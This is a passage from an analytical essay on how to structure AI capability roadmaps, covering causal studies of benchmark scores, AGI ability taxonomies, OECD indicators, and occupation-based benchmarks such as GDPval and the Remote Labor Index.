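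Search still depends on what a model can already do. Suppose a model uses a helpful operation in 10% of its attempts, and that attempts succeed half the time with the operation and one time in ten without it. Out of 100 attempts, five succeed with the operation and nine without it. The operation therefore appears in 36% of the successes, and training on these makes it more common. Kong and colleagues show that the increase in the operation's use is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, where *p* is how often the model uses it and Δ is the difference it makes to the success rate. If the model never uses the operation, *p* is zero and training has nothing to reinforce. A missing operation can therefore block progress by search, but a developer may be able to supply it through worked examples. Kong and colleagues got their best results from worked solutions that covered every operation, followed by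 search on new combinations.

These findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, who added practice on parts to practice on wholes instead of replacing one with the other. In work by Ye and others on symbolic reasoning, which He and colleagues cite, practice on single facts mainly sped up learning and did not determine whether it happened.

The experiments suggest that *d*(C), the interval between meeting the last requirement and closing the accounts, can be long even when systems do every part almost perfectly. But they used fairly small models and mostly artificial problems, so we can't tell from them how long the interval would be for a leading system doing real bookkeeping. A small trial by He and colleagues on requests that need several software tools did show the same asymmetry.

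### A causal chain from leaderboard scores

Retraining a large model to test every possible arrow would be very expensive. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to recover the arrows from models that already exist. They used the scores of 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks:

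- following instructions that a program can check (IFEval)
- mixed reasoning problems (BBH)
- hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5)
- graduate-level science (GPQA)
- reasoning about stories (MUSR)
- broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

The base model behind a fine-tuned (further trained) model is a common cause of its capabilities, since versions of a strong base tend to do well on everything. Jin and colleagues could identify the base of 3,360 models, and they analysed the models built on each base separately. Differences in the scale of the original training can't explain differences between models with the same base.

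They then assumed that three hidden capabilities, *z*₁ to *z*₃, lie behind the scores:

*z*₁ = *s*₁*u*₁

*z*₂ = *a* *z*₁ + *s*₂*u*₂

*z*₃ = *b* *z*₁ + *c* *z*₂ + *s*₃*u*₃

Each *u* is an independent source of variation, such as a difference in fine-tuning, that directly affects only one capability. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are the strengths of the arrows, and they may differ between base models. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the three capabilities, with weights that are the same for every base model.

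This last assumption makes it possible to infer the direction of the arrows. Within each group, independent component analysis separates the sources if their variation doesn't follow a bell curve. The first capability has only one source, so the combination of benchmarks that reveals this source should be the same in every group. The program looks for that combination, removes its influence and repeats this for the next capability. It tries every way of matching the sources between groups and keeps the one that fits best.

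The main result comes from four base models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Jin and colleagues named each of the three factors after the benchmarks it tracked most closely. The chain runs from general problem solving through instruction following to mathematics. One extra point of instruction following is estimated to add 0.27 to 0.31 points of mathematics in the Llama groups and 0.54 to 0.59 in the Qwen groups. The suggested mechanism is plausible, since a model taking a mathematics test must interpret the problem correctly and answer in the right format.

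They also tested this dependency directly by training base models to follow instructions. GPT-4 wrote the sample answers because the benchmark had none, so the experiment is also a small example of supply.

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
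| Gemma-2-9B (not among the four) | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Multiplying each weight by the gain in instruction following predicts a gain of about ten points in mathematics for each of the first three models. The actual gains were zero, five and three. The experiment therefore gives some support for the arrow's direction in Qwen models, but much less for its estimated strength. The comparison may make the theory look slightly worse than it is, because the training used the benchmark's prompts, so some of the gain in instruction following may just be familiarity with the test.

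There is no comparable test of the arrow from general problem solving to instruction following. When Jin and colleagues trained models on the mixed reasoning problems, the models' scores barely improved even on those problems. The researchers suspect that general ability depends mostly on the computing power used to train the base model.

### Testing the assumptions behind the chain

The equations are linear, so each extra point of instruction following adds the same amount to the mathematics score at every level. This can't always hold, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model that solves 5% of hard problems may know too little mathematics to benefit from better formatting, while a model at 23% may be losing marks for formatting on problems it can solve. That could explain why Llama gained nothing. A weighted sum also can't represent a strict requirement, because it lets a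 surplus of one capability compensate for the complete absence of another.

The method also arranges the three factors in a chain by design. A weight can turn out to be zero, but the equations don't allow two capabilities to be correlated without either affecting the other, a possibility Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The chain is therefore weak evidence for a milestone sequence rather than a branching structure.

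Jin and colleagues used only four base models, and their choice of these four depended on the results. Among the eight most common base models, five had similar patterns of scores, and dropping one of the five gave the best fit. When they added two smaller base models, the first factor changed from general problem solving into a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. The arrow from instruction following to mathematics remained, though it was weaker in the Llama groups. The match between factors and benchmarks held up well for descendants of Llama-2-7B, which was not among the four. It failed for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, where guessing the average would have predicted the instruction-following factor better.

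Other common causes also remain after controlling for the base model. Some leaderboard models did worse on average than their base model, presumably because of poor fine-tuning, which can damage several abilities at once. When Jin and colleagues removed these models, the weight of general problem solving on instruction following in the Llama-3-8B group fell from 2.76 to 0.59, and the equations fitted the data less well. Failed fine-tuning may therefore explain much of the original weight.

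The names of the factors are the weakest part of the interpretation. The factor named instruction following gives a weight of 0.93 to the instruction benchmark, but also 0.77 to mathematics. If a model improved by ten points in mathematics only, its "instruction following" would rise by almost eight. We should therefore expect this factor to help predict mathematics. Even if following instructions better does raise mathematics scores, the gain might come from formatting, because a model can lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong format. Regrading the same answers without regard to format would show how much of the gain came from better mathematics.

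### Moravec's paradox

Another way to decide which capabilities depend on which is to copy the order in which people learn them. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of language-model abilities, uses child development as one source of evidence about which capabilities are basic, though it doesn't claim that models go through the stages of human development.

The classic objection is Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers found it much easier to give computers an adult's skill at draughts or intelligence tests than a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He argued that this is because natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them effortlessly and underestimate how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, but it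 may need much less computation. If Moravec is right, children learn in the order they do partly because of what they inherit, and a machine that starts with something else may learn in a different order.

Language models show similar reversals. Liu and colleagues tested models on composite tasks, such as translating the Spanish "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. The models learned to translate, but their accuracy on composites that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training. Most eight-year-olds can spell "hello" backwards, but few can translate Spanish. These models were small, but stronger models are uneven too. Unlike people, the models in Haznitrama and colleagues' study did better on abstract patterns presented as text than as images, and GPT-5 misread a customer's simple remark in Surge AI's shop. When Jin and colleagues applied their method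 to three mathematics tests, it placed college mathematics at the root of the chain, before elementary and high-school mathematics.

However, the paradox doesn't provide a better order. Reversing the human order would also fail, because the models in Liu and colleagues' study learned to copy text and find facts in a passage before they could do multi-step arithmetic, much as children do.

Some arrows hold for any learner because they follow logically from what the task requires, so we can draw them without studying children or machines. If a task asks for a list of matched invoices as well as the final balance, any system that completes the task has matched the invoices. The inequality that He and colleagues give for the first operation in a sequence is a precise version of this idea, and it holds however the system learned.

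Logical dependencies hold in fewer cases than they seem to, because when a task asks only for a result, a system may be able to get it without performing the obvious steps. For example, halving a number and then doubling it seems to require knowing how to halve, but a system that just repeats the original number will always be right. Such shortcuts might explain the three composites that arrived before both of their parts. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* makes the related point that a higher capability may rely on a lower one to different degrees in different situations.

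Whether an arrow is logical therefore depends on how precisely the roadmap states the milestone. If the milestone is "Close the month's accounts", a system could email the suppliers instead of telephoning them, so being able to use the telephone is a requirement only in practice. Any system would need that ability if the milestone were "Telephone the suppliers whose invoices are missing, then close the accounts".

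## Grouping tasks by the abilities they need

Dependency graphs and roadmaps organised by type of task both require deciding where one capability ends and the next begins. A roadmap of this kind sorts tasks into families, sets milestones for each family, and records how far the best systems have come. A forecaster can then test a few tasks from each family and infer performance on the rest, but only if the tasks within a family need similar abilities.

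### A test for a task family

If two tasks belong to the same family, success on one should predict success on the other even among AI systems of equal overall capability. Overall capability has to be equal because strong systems do well at most things, which makes almost any two tasks look related across a wide range of systems.

Suppose 40 systems have the same average score on a broad set of tests, and half of them can match the bakery's invoices to its deliveries.

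| | Can check expense claims | Can telephone a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 systems that can match invoices | 16 | 11 |
| 20 systems that cannot | 6 | 11 |

Matching invoices and checking expense claims pass the test. Telephoning does not belong with them.

When systems differ in overall capability, researchers can use a *partial correlation* instead:

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

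Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two tasks, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with overall capability. If each task correlates at 0.8 with overall capability, and nothing else links them, they will correlate at 0.64 with each other and the partial correlation will be zero. If they correlate at 0.8 with each other instead, the partial correlation is 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44. Researchers should measure overall capability on tasks outside the proposed family, since otherwise the adjustment removes part of the correlation they are looking for. They should also use tests in different formats, because two multiple-choice tests may correlate only through their shared format.

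Some of the factor studies come close to running this test. Hardy and colleagues found that each benchmark had its own factor in addition to the general one, though questions in a benchmark often share a format as well as an ability. Zhu's four benchmarks of paid work did not form a separate factor.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) sort more than 200 benchmarks into four groups: general intelligence, professional expertise, alignment with human preferences, and value to society. They report an average correlation of only 0.23 between groups and conclude that the four are distinct. The correlation is probably low partly because the last two groups concern a model's behavior and effects more than its abilities. Showing that the groups are distinct would also require higher correlations within groups than between them.

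### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists used factor analysis to group these abilities into three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition with a standard list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, which they divide among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

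| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, but none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. A forecaster who knew only that the total had doubled would have wrongly predicted gains in all three. Developers have since released stronger models, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relies on these scores.

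The definition is a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed benchmark, so anyone can grade a system, but two graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the definition's precise standard of comparison, the well-educated adult, but notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough. For example, a system might reconcile a bakery's accounts perfectly whenever the owner asks, but never notice when a reconciliation is overdue.

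The total also depends on how one divides the abilities. Long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability in the standard list but two of the ten domains here. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five domains from the same theory and gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. A system without a body but with perfect scores in everything else would get 50% on that scheme and could get 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme.

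In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting abilities equally. A system that scored 90% for speed would earn nine points towards AGI even if it could not remember anything between sessions. Changing the weights would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a high score for one ability could still make up for a low score for another.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the kind of average instead. The usual formula for doing this is

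*M* = ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

where each *x* is a domain score between 0 and 1. With *p* = 1, it gives the ordinary average. Lowering *p* makes the weakest domains count for more. With *p* = 0.5, the scores in the table give GPT-4 15% and GPT-5 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is zero for both models because neither can store memories. That exposes the missing ability but hides all the progress between the two. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* avoids choosing a single exponent by comparing models over a range of them.

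Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total score can mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile of domain scores. They weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth, and regard other weights as reasonable. The weights don't affect which systems count as AGI, because AGI requires a score of 100%, which means full marks in every domain. They do affect intermediate scores, and therefore how far away AGI appears to be, which is often what a forecaster most wants to know.

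### Scales and profiles

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 after five years of development. They rate AI in nine domains, each on a scale from 1 (the easiest capabilities) to 5 (the hardest). Three domains concern sensing and acting in the physical world (vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence). The other six are language; problem solving; creativity; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters, and another 25 reviewed them.

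Each of the nine scales is a short milestone sequence, but levels on different scales have no set order. For example, AI could reach level 4 in language before or after it reaches level 3 in problem solving. The scales together therefore form a partial order, and a forecaster can assume a different rate of progress for each domain. In the published ratings, the OECD put language at level 3 and both social interaction and problem solving at level 2.

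Like Wang and Sun's levels for robots, the OECD's levels each combine several properties, so some systems don't fit neatly into any one level. Level 3 in language includes reliable use of meaning, advanced logical and social reasoning, the ability to process text, speech and images, support for many languages, and adaptation through learning. A system could have all of these except adaptation through learning. Level 2 in social interaction includes combining simple movements to express emotions, which a text-only chatbot cannot do even if it writes tactfully.

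The OECD finalised these ratings in November 2024, so they predate GPT-5. It published the scales as a beta version and invited researchers to help improve them. It eventually hopes to develop a systematic set of AI tests comparable to PISA, its international assessment of school pupils (OECD, *From PISA to AI*). The OECD (2026) has also mapped the indicators to occupations.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI with people more directly, using ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the basic faculties.

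Evaluators would test a system on tasks that isolate each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result for each faculty is the percentage of these adults whom the system outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that systems cannot have trained on the answers, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results.

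The paper contains no real results, and its example profiles are all of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework in March 2026, they also launched a hackathon to build the evaluations.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not necessarily of all ten together. Suppose human scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. A system exactly at the median in every faculty would then outperform only one person in 11 in all ten, and the rest would each be better than it in at least one.

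### Capabilities in layers

The OECD scales and the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues do not show which abilities support which. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, published in July 2026, divides 91 subskills into 14 domains and arranges the domains in three layers.

| Layer | Domains |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception, attention, memory |
| Constructed | Language (meaning), language (use in context), reasoning, emotion, theory of mind |
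| Integrative | Metacognition, social reasoning and interaction, planning and decision-making, creativity and innovation, cultural competence, moral reasoning |

Two criteria determine where a domain is placed. *Developmental precedence* means that an ability appears early in people, instead of developing later by coordinating earlier abilities. For example, infants already show attention and memory, while performance on difficult planning problems keeps improving into early adulthood. *Functional support* means that one ability typically draws on another. Understanding a long text draws on memory of its earlier parts, and judging an action morally draws on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe and intend. When the two criteria conflicted, functional support had more weight.

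A link between layers means that a capability "typically draws on" certain abilities, which is weaker than needing them, so the link does not yet establish a dependency. Both criteria also rest on evidence about people. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* acknowledges this and treats the links as hypotheses. To test them, it suggests training one model directly on an integrative capability and another first on the abilities thought to support it. Sun and colleagues' experiment on two-step reasoning tested a similar hypothesis on a small scale.

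Researchers who start from human cognitive science can still disagree about which abilities are basic. Burnell and colleagues count metacognition and planning among the basic building blocks, whereas the three-layer taxonomy puts both in its top layer. If a system plans badly, a developer using the taxonomy would check its memory and reasoning first. A developer using Burnell and colleagues' scheme would have less reason to check other abilities before testing planning itself.

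A more immediate use of the taxonomy is to find neglected abilities. Three language models used it to label 15,934 papers from four large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, and a fourth settled the harder disagreements. About 22% of the papers directly studied meaning in language and 21% studied reasoning, but six domains, including theory of mind, creativity and moral reasoning, each appeared in fewer than 2%. A well-studied domain may also have gaps. Among papers on attention, 99% dealt with selecting relevant information, but only 22% with sustaining attention over time.

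Some topics appeared in the same papers far more often than chance would predict. If researchers had chosen topics independently, about two papers would have studied both theory of mind and social reasoning, but 62 did. These counts show which abilities interest the same researchers, but they don't show whether those abilities depend on each other in a model.

Wang and colleagues make a bolder claim about layers. They argue that professional expertise requires general intelligence, that alignment requires expertise, and that value to society requires alignment. For support they cite Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational goals from remembering facts up to evaluation and creation, and Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. They express a model's usefulness as

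*U* = *C*₁ × *η*₂*C*₂ × *η*₃*C*₃ × *η*₄*C*₄

where the *C*s are scores from 0 to 1 for the four levels, and each *η* is the proportion of one level's capability that carries over to the next.

The formula doesn't support their conclusion that the weakest level determines usefulness, because raising the strongest score by 10% increases *U* by 10%, exactly as raising the weakest score by 10% does. The formula also doesn't express a hierarchy, since swapping the scores for general intelligence and value to society leaves *U* unchanged if the coefficients stay fixed. The low correlation between their groups is compatible with strict dependence only if most models already have enough of each lower capability for the next.

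Wang and colleagues call the formula a conceptual aid to diagnosis and leave measuring its coefficients to future work. Their advice to look for the cause of a failure in a lower level before retraining a higher one may still be useful. But Bloom classified goals for students and Maslow described human motivation, so their work isn't evidence that language models need these capabilities in this order.

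### One set of accounts in two schemes

Checking the bakery's March bank statement against its ledger shows how much the choice of categories matters. The task requires several abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues would classify differently. One reasonable placement is as follows.

| Part of the task | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
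| Read the two documents | Reading and writing | Perception |
| Compare entries quickly and accurately | Speed | Attention |
| Know the relevant accounting rules | No clear place | Memory |
| Keep track of a running total | Working memory | Executive functions |
| Work out why two entries differ | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning |
| Notice a mistake in one's own work | No clear place | Metacognition |
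| Apply a rule the owner explained last week | Long-term memory storage | Learning and memory |

Hendrycks and colleagues omit specialised professional know-how because they want to measure general cognitive ability, not economic value. Burnell and colleagues explicitly include financial knowledge. They exclude speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it separately.

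These differences affect how we interpret a failure. Suppose a system enters a payment twice and never notices. Under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, this is partly a weakness in metacognition, one of the areas where they find existing tests inadequate. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme has no separate score for noticing one's own errors, so the failure would probably lower the reasoning score or not show up in the scores at all.

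The schemes treat the example of a rule explained last week more similarly. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions asks a system to format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier that week, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in the domain this question tests. Burnell and colleagues would also ask whether the system failed to take in the rule (learning) or lost it afterwards (memory), though they admit the two may be hard to separate.

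Neither scheme has a row for bookkeeping, which draws on at least five domains in one scheme and seven in the other. Many other tasks draw on the same domains. To place bookkeeping on a roadmap, an author therefore has to list both the abilities and which of them each task needs. Checking bank statements and checking expense claims may form a family because they need much the same mix of abilities. The test for a family can confirm this without settling which list of abilities is right.

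### Human categories and machine abilities

In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, an OECD chapter from the time of GPT-3, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that human tests and categories suit machines at all. Psychologists designed the tests to distinguish between people, so the tests assume the knowledge and abilities that all people share. Davis suggests that a program might correctly answer a school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, yet not know whether you can fold a watermelon.

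People can also usually combine two skills that they have separately. In May 2020, Google's search engine could name the largest US state and give the population of Alaska, but it could not give the population of the largest state when asked. Most of Davis's examples are now out of date, but his objection doesn't depend on them. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll domains group abilities together because people's scores on them correlate, and human data cannot show that machines' scores do too.

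GPT-5's results in auditory processing show why such groupings are worth checking. It received full marks for transcribing speech, but none for keeping a rhythm, judging music or handling the separate sounds in words, such as deciding whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. One system's uneven scores don't prove that the skills are unrelated, because some may be harder than others. Testing many systems could also make the skills look more closely related than they are, because models with no audio input would fail every auditory task. The scores would then correlate even if the skills shared only the need to receive sound.

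Burnell and colleagues concede that some human abilities may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will develop abilities outside their list. They have already added a separate category for text perception, because language models receive text directly instead of seeing it on a page. They also define faculties by what a system can do, not by how it does it, and recommend including tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They argue that testing narrow abilities separately makes it harder for a system's strengths to mask its weaknesses, and that rephrasing questions helps to expose memorised answers.

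These are good reasons to use human categories in defining AGI, because if the goal is to match human versatility, a missing human ability matters however machines are organised. They are weaker reasons for a forecaster to assume that progress on one task in a category will carry over to another, which needs evidence from machines.

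## Occupations as bundles of tasks

A roadmap can also take its categories from the labour market. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an *employment test*. To pass it, machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Nilsson hoped developers would build general systems that could learn a job by being taught, as a new employee does, rather than a separate program for each job.

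The test needs no theory of intelligence, and it doesn't assume that machines will become able to do jobs in any particular order. But the fraction depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. Suppose nine of ten occupations each employ 1% of workers and the tenth employs the other 91%. Machines that can do the nine small occupations can do 90% of occupations but only 9% of workers' jobs. Doing a job "acceptably" is also a lower standard than HLMI, which requires machines to be better and cheaper than people.

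Counting only fully automated jobs hides partial progress. A system that keeps a bakery's ledger perfectly but can't telephone a supplier gets no credit. Most later measurements therefore break occupations into tasks, although a job may remain even after most of its tasks are automated.

### From job descriptions to benchmarks

The usual source for these tasks is O*NET, a public database from the US Department of Labor that covers almost 1,000 occupations. It lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their relevance, importance and frequency. It also rates how much of each skill, ability and area of knowledge the occupation requires. The database describes what employers need from people, so researchers still have to work out which parts of each occupation a machine can do.

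Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020), in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, connected jobs to AI research through cognitive abilities. They described work using 59 general tasks from O*NET and surveys of workers, linked the tasks to 14 abilities, and linked the abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. In outline, an occupation's exposure to AI is

*E* = *w*₁*A*₁ + … + *w*₁₄*A*₁₄

where each *w* is the weight of an ability in the occupation's tasks and each *A* is the amount of AI research on benchmarks that need this ability. For example, if bookkeeping drew 70% on attention and 30% on communication, and the research activity were 0.6 and 0.2, the exposure would be 0.48.

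The middle layer makes it possible to estimate exposure for tasks that no benchmark covers. The links can also be followed in reverse, from an occupation to the areas of research most likely to affect it. However, the amount of research on a benchmark measures attention, not how well machines perform. Researchers may write a lot about a benchmark because every system fails it, and lose interest once systems have mastered it. The sum also lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. Finally, the links depend on the assumption that machines need the same abilities for a task as people do.

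### Testing samples of professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoided this chain of inferences by giving AI systems samples of the work itself. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An AI model classified every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

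Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared work by humans and AI without being told which was which. In October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had won or tied 70.9%.

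Two equally good professionals would each win or tie about half the time, or somewhat more if ties were common, so 100% is not the natural target on this scale. The judgements are also noisy, since human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some graders could probably guess which work came from a machine, because Grok occasionally named itself. With only five graded tasks per occupation, the results are a better guide to office work in general than to any single job.

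Some of the failures had little to do with professional ability. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to carefully check its work removed them all and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

The larger limitation is that each request contains everything the worker needs to know. In real jobs, working out what to do is often part of the work, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. GDPval also leaves out manual work, communication between people, and tasks that depend on proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. It could therefore include preparing the bakery's monthly accounts from a complete set of files, but not phoning suppliers for missing files.

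### Testing whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that had already been done for clients, most of them bought from freelancers. The projects belong to 23 categories used by the freelancing website Upwork, including video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues preferred these categories to O*NET's because they found O*NET's better suited to long-term occupations.

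Each project has a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 2.1%, about one project fewer. By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 16.1% (Import AI, 2026), achieved by Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports rates of 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With about 240 projects, the 95% interval around 16.1% is roughly 11% to 21%, so chance in the choice of projects can't account for the rise.

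The evaluators in the original study agreed 94.4% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Agreement will be more informative once systems succeed more often, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the work becomes more complex.

Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate *autoflation*, the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set when a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project. Suppose one project costs $100 and another $900, and an AI can do only the first, for $5. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls only from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%.

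The failures in the first tests were often basic. About 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One common fault was a video far shorter than the client requested, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code for interactive charts.

A set of past projects can't show directly whether AI could take over jobs that don't exist yet. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI may be different, because a system able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs. This argument, which is close to Nilsson's hope for teachable systems, holds only if the system hasn't simply trained on work resembling the test. That is one reason the researchers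 keep 230 of the projects private.

### Why one score can be high and the other low

The same generation of models approached parity with professionals on GDPval and failed almost everything on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of work | 44 occupations in O*NET | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, videos, games |
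| What counts as success | Winning or tying against a professional | Matching a professional and satisfying a client |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The length of the projects explains part of the difference. Suppose a system has a 48% chance of doing seven hours' work well enough, and a longer project is a series of such pieces, all of which must succeed. Its chance of completing a 29-hour project is then about 5%. But half of the freelance projects take 11.5 hours or less, and the system would have at least a 30% chance of completing each of those. If length were the only difference, the automation rate would therefore be at least 15%, six times the actual figure.

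The type of work probably matters more. GDPval draws on office occupations, where much of the work is writing and calculation, while the freelance projects involve far more visual design, audio and video. Many of these projects also require a system to inspect what it has made, for example by walking through a 3D building or playing a game. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to AI agents' inability to check and correct such work.

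This doesn't yet show that the two benchmarks need separate capabilities, because the freelance projects could just be higher on the same scale of difficulty. The test for a task family could help settle this, but not with the first Remote Labor Index results, which were so close to zero that a single project could change the ranking.

The scores also correspond to different uses. A system that fails half the time can still save an expert time. If checking its work takes an hour and 48% of the results are usable, an expert who tries the system first and redoes the unusable work spends an average of 1 + 0.52 × 7, or 4.6 hours, on a seven-hour task. Patwardhan and colleagues found potential savings of this kind. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a client could use the system instead of the expert.

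Even a perfect score on both would fall short of Nilsson's test. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

In a larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast sudden jumps in narrow areas with steady improvement across a broad range of tasks. They collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET, and found mostly steady, broad improvement. This gives some support to forecasters who assume that AI improves at different kinds of office work together. However, the study included only text-based tasks that language models could attempt,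 so it left out much of the visual work on which the freelance projects depend.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that thinking about occupations instead of tasks can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of "full automation of labor", in which machines could do every occupation, only by 2116.

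The order of these dates is puzzling. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task could also do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Coordinating the tasks is also a task, so it isn't an exception.

Grace and colleagues' questionnaire defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. Both definitions in the questionnaire include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and ask respondents to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain a delay, since companies often take decades to adopt a technology, but it doesn't match the questionnaire's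 definitions.

Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Grace and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations and say they don't know which is right.

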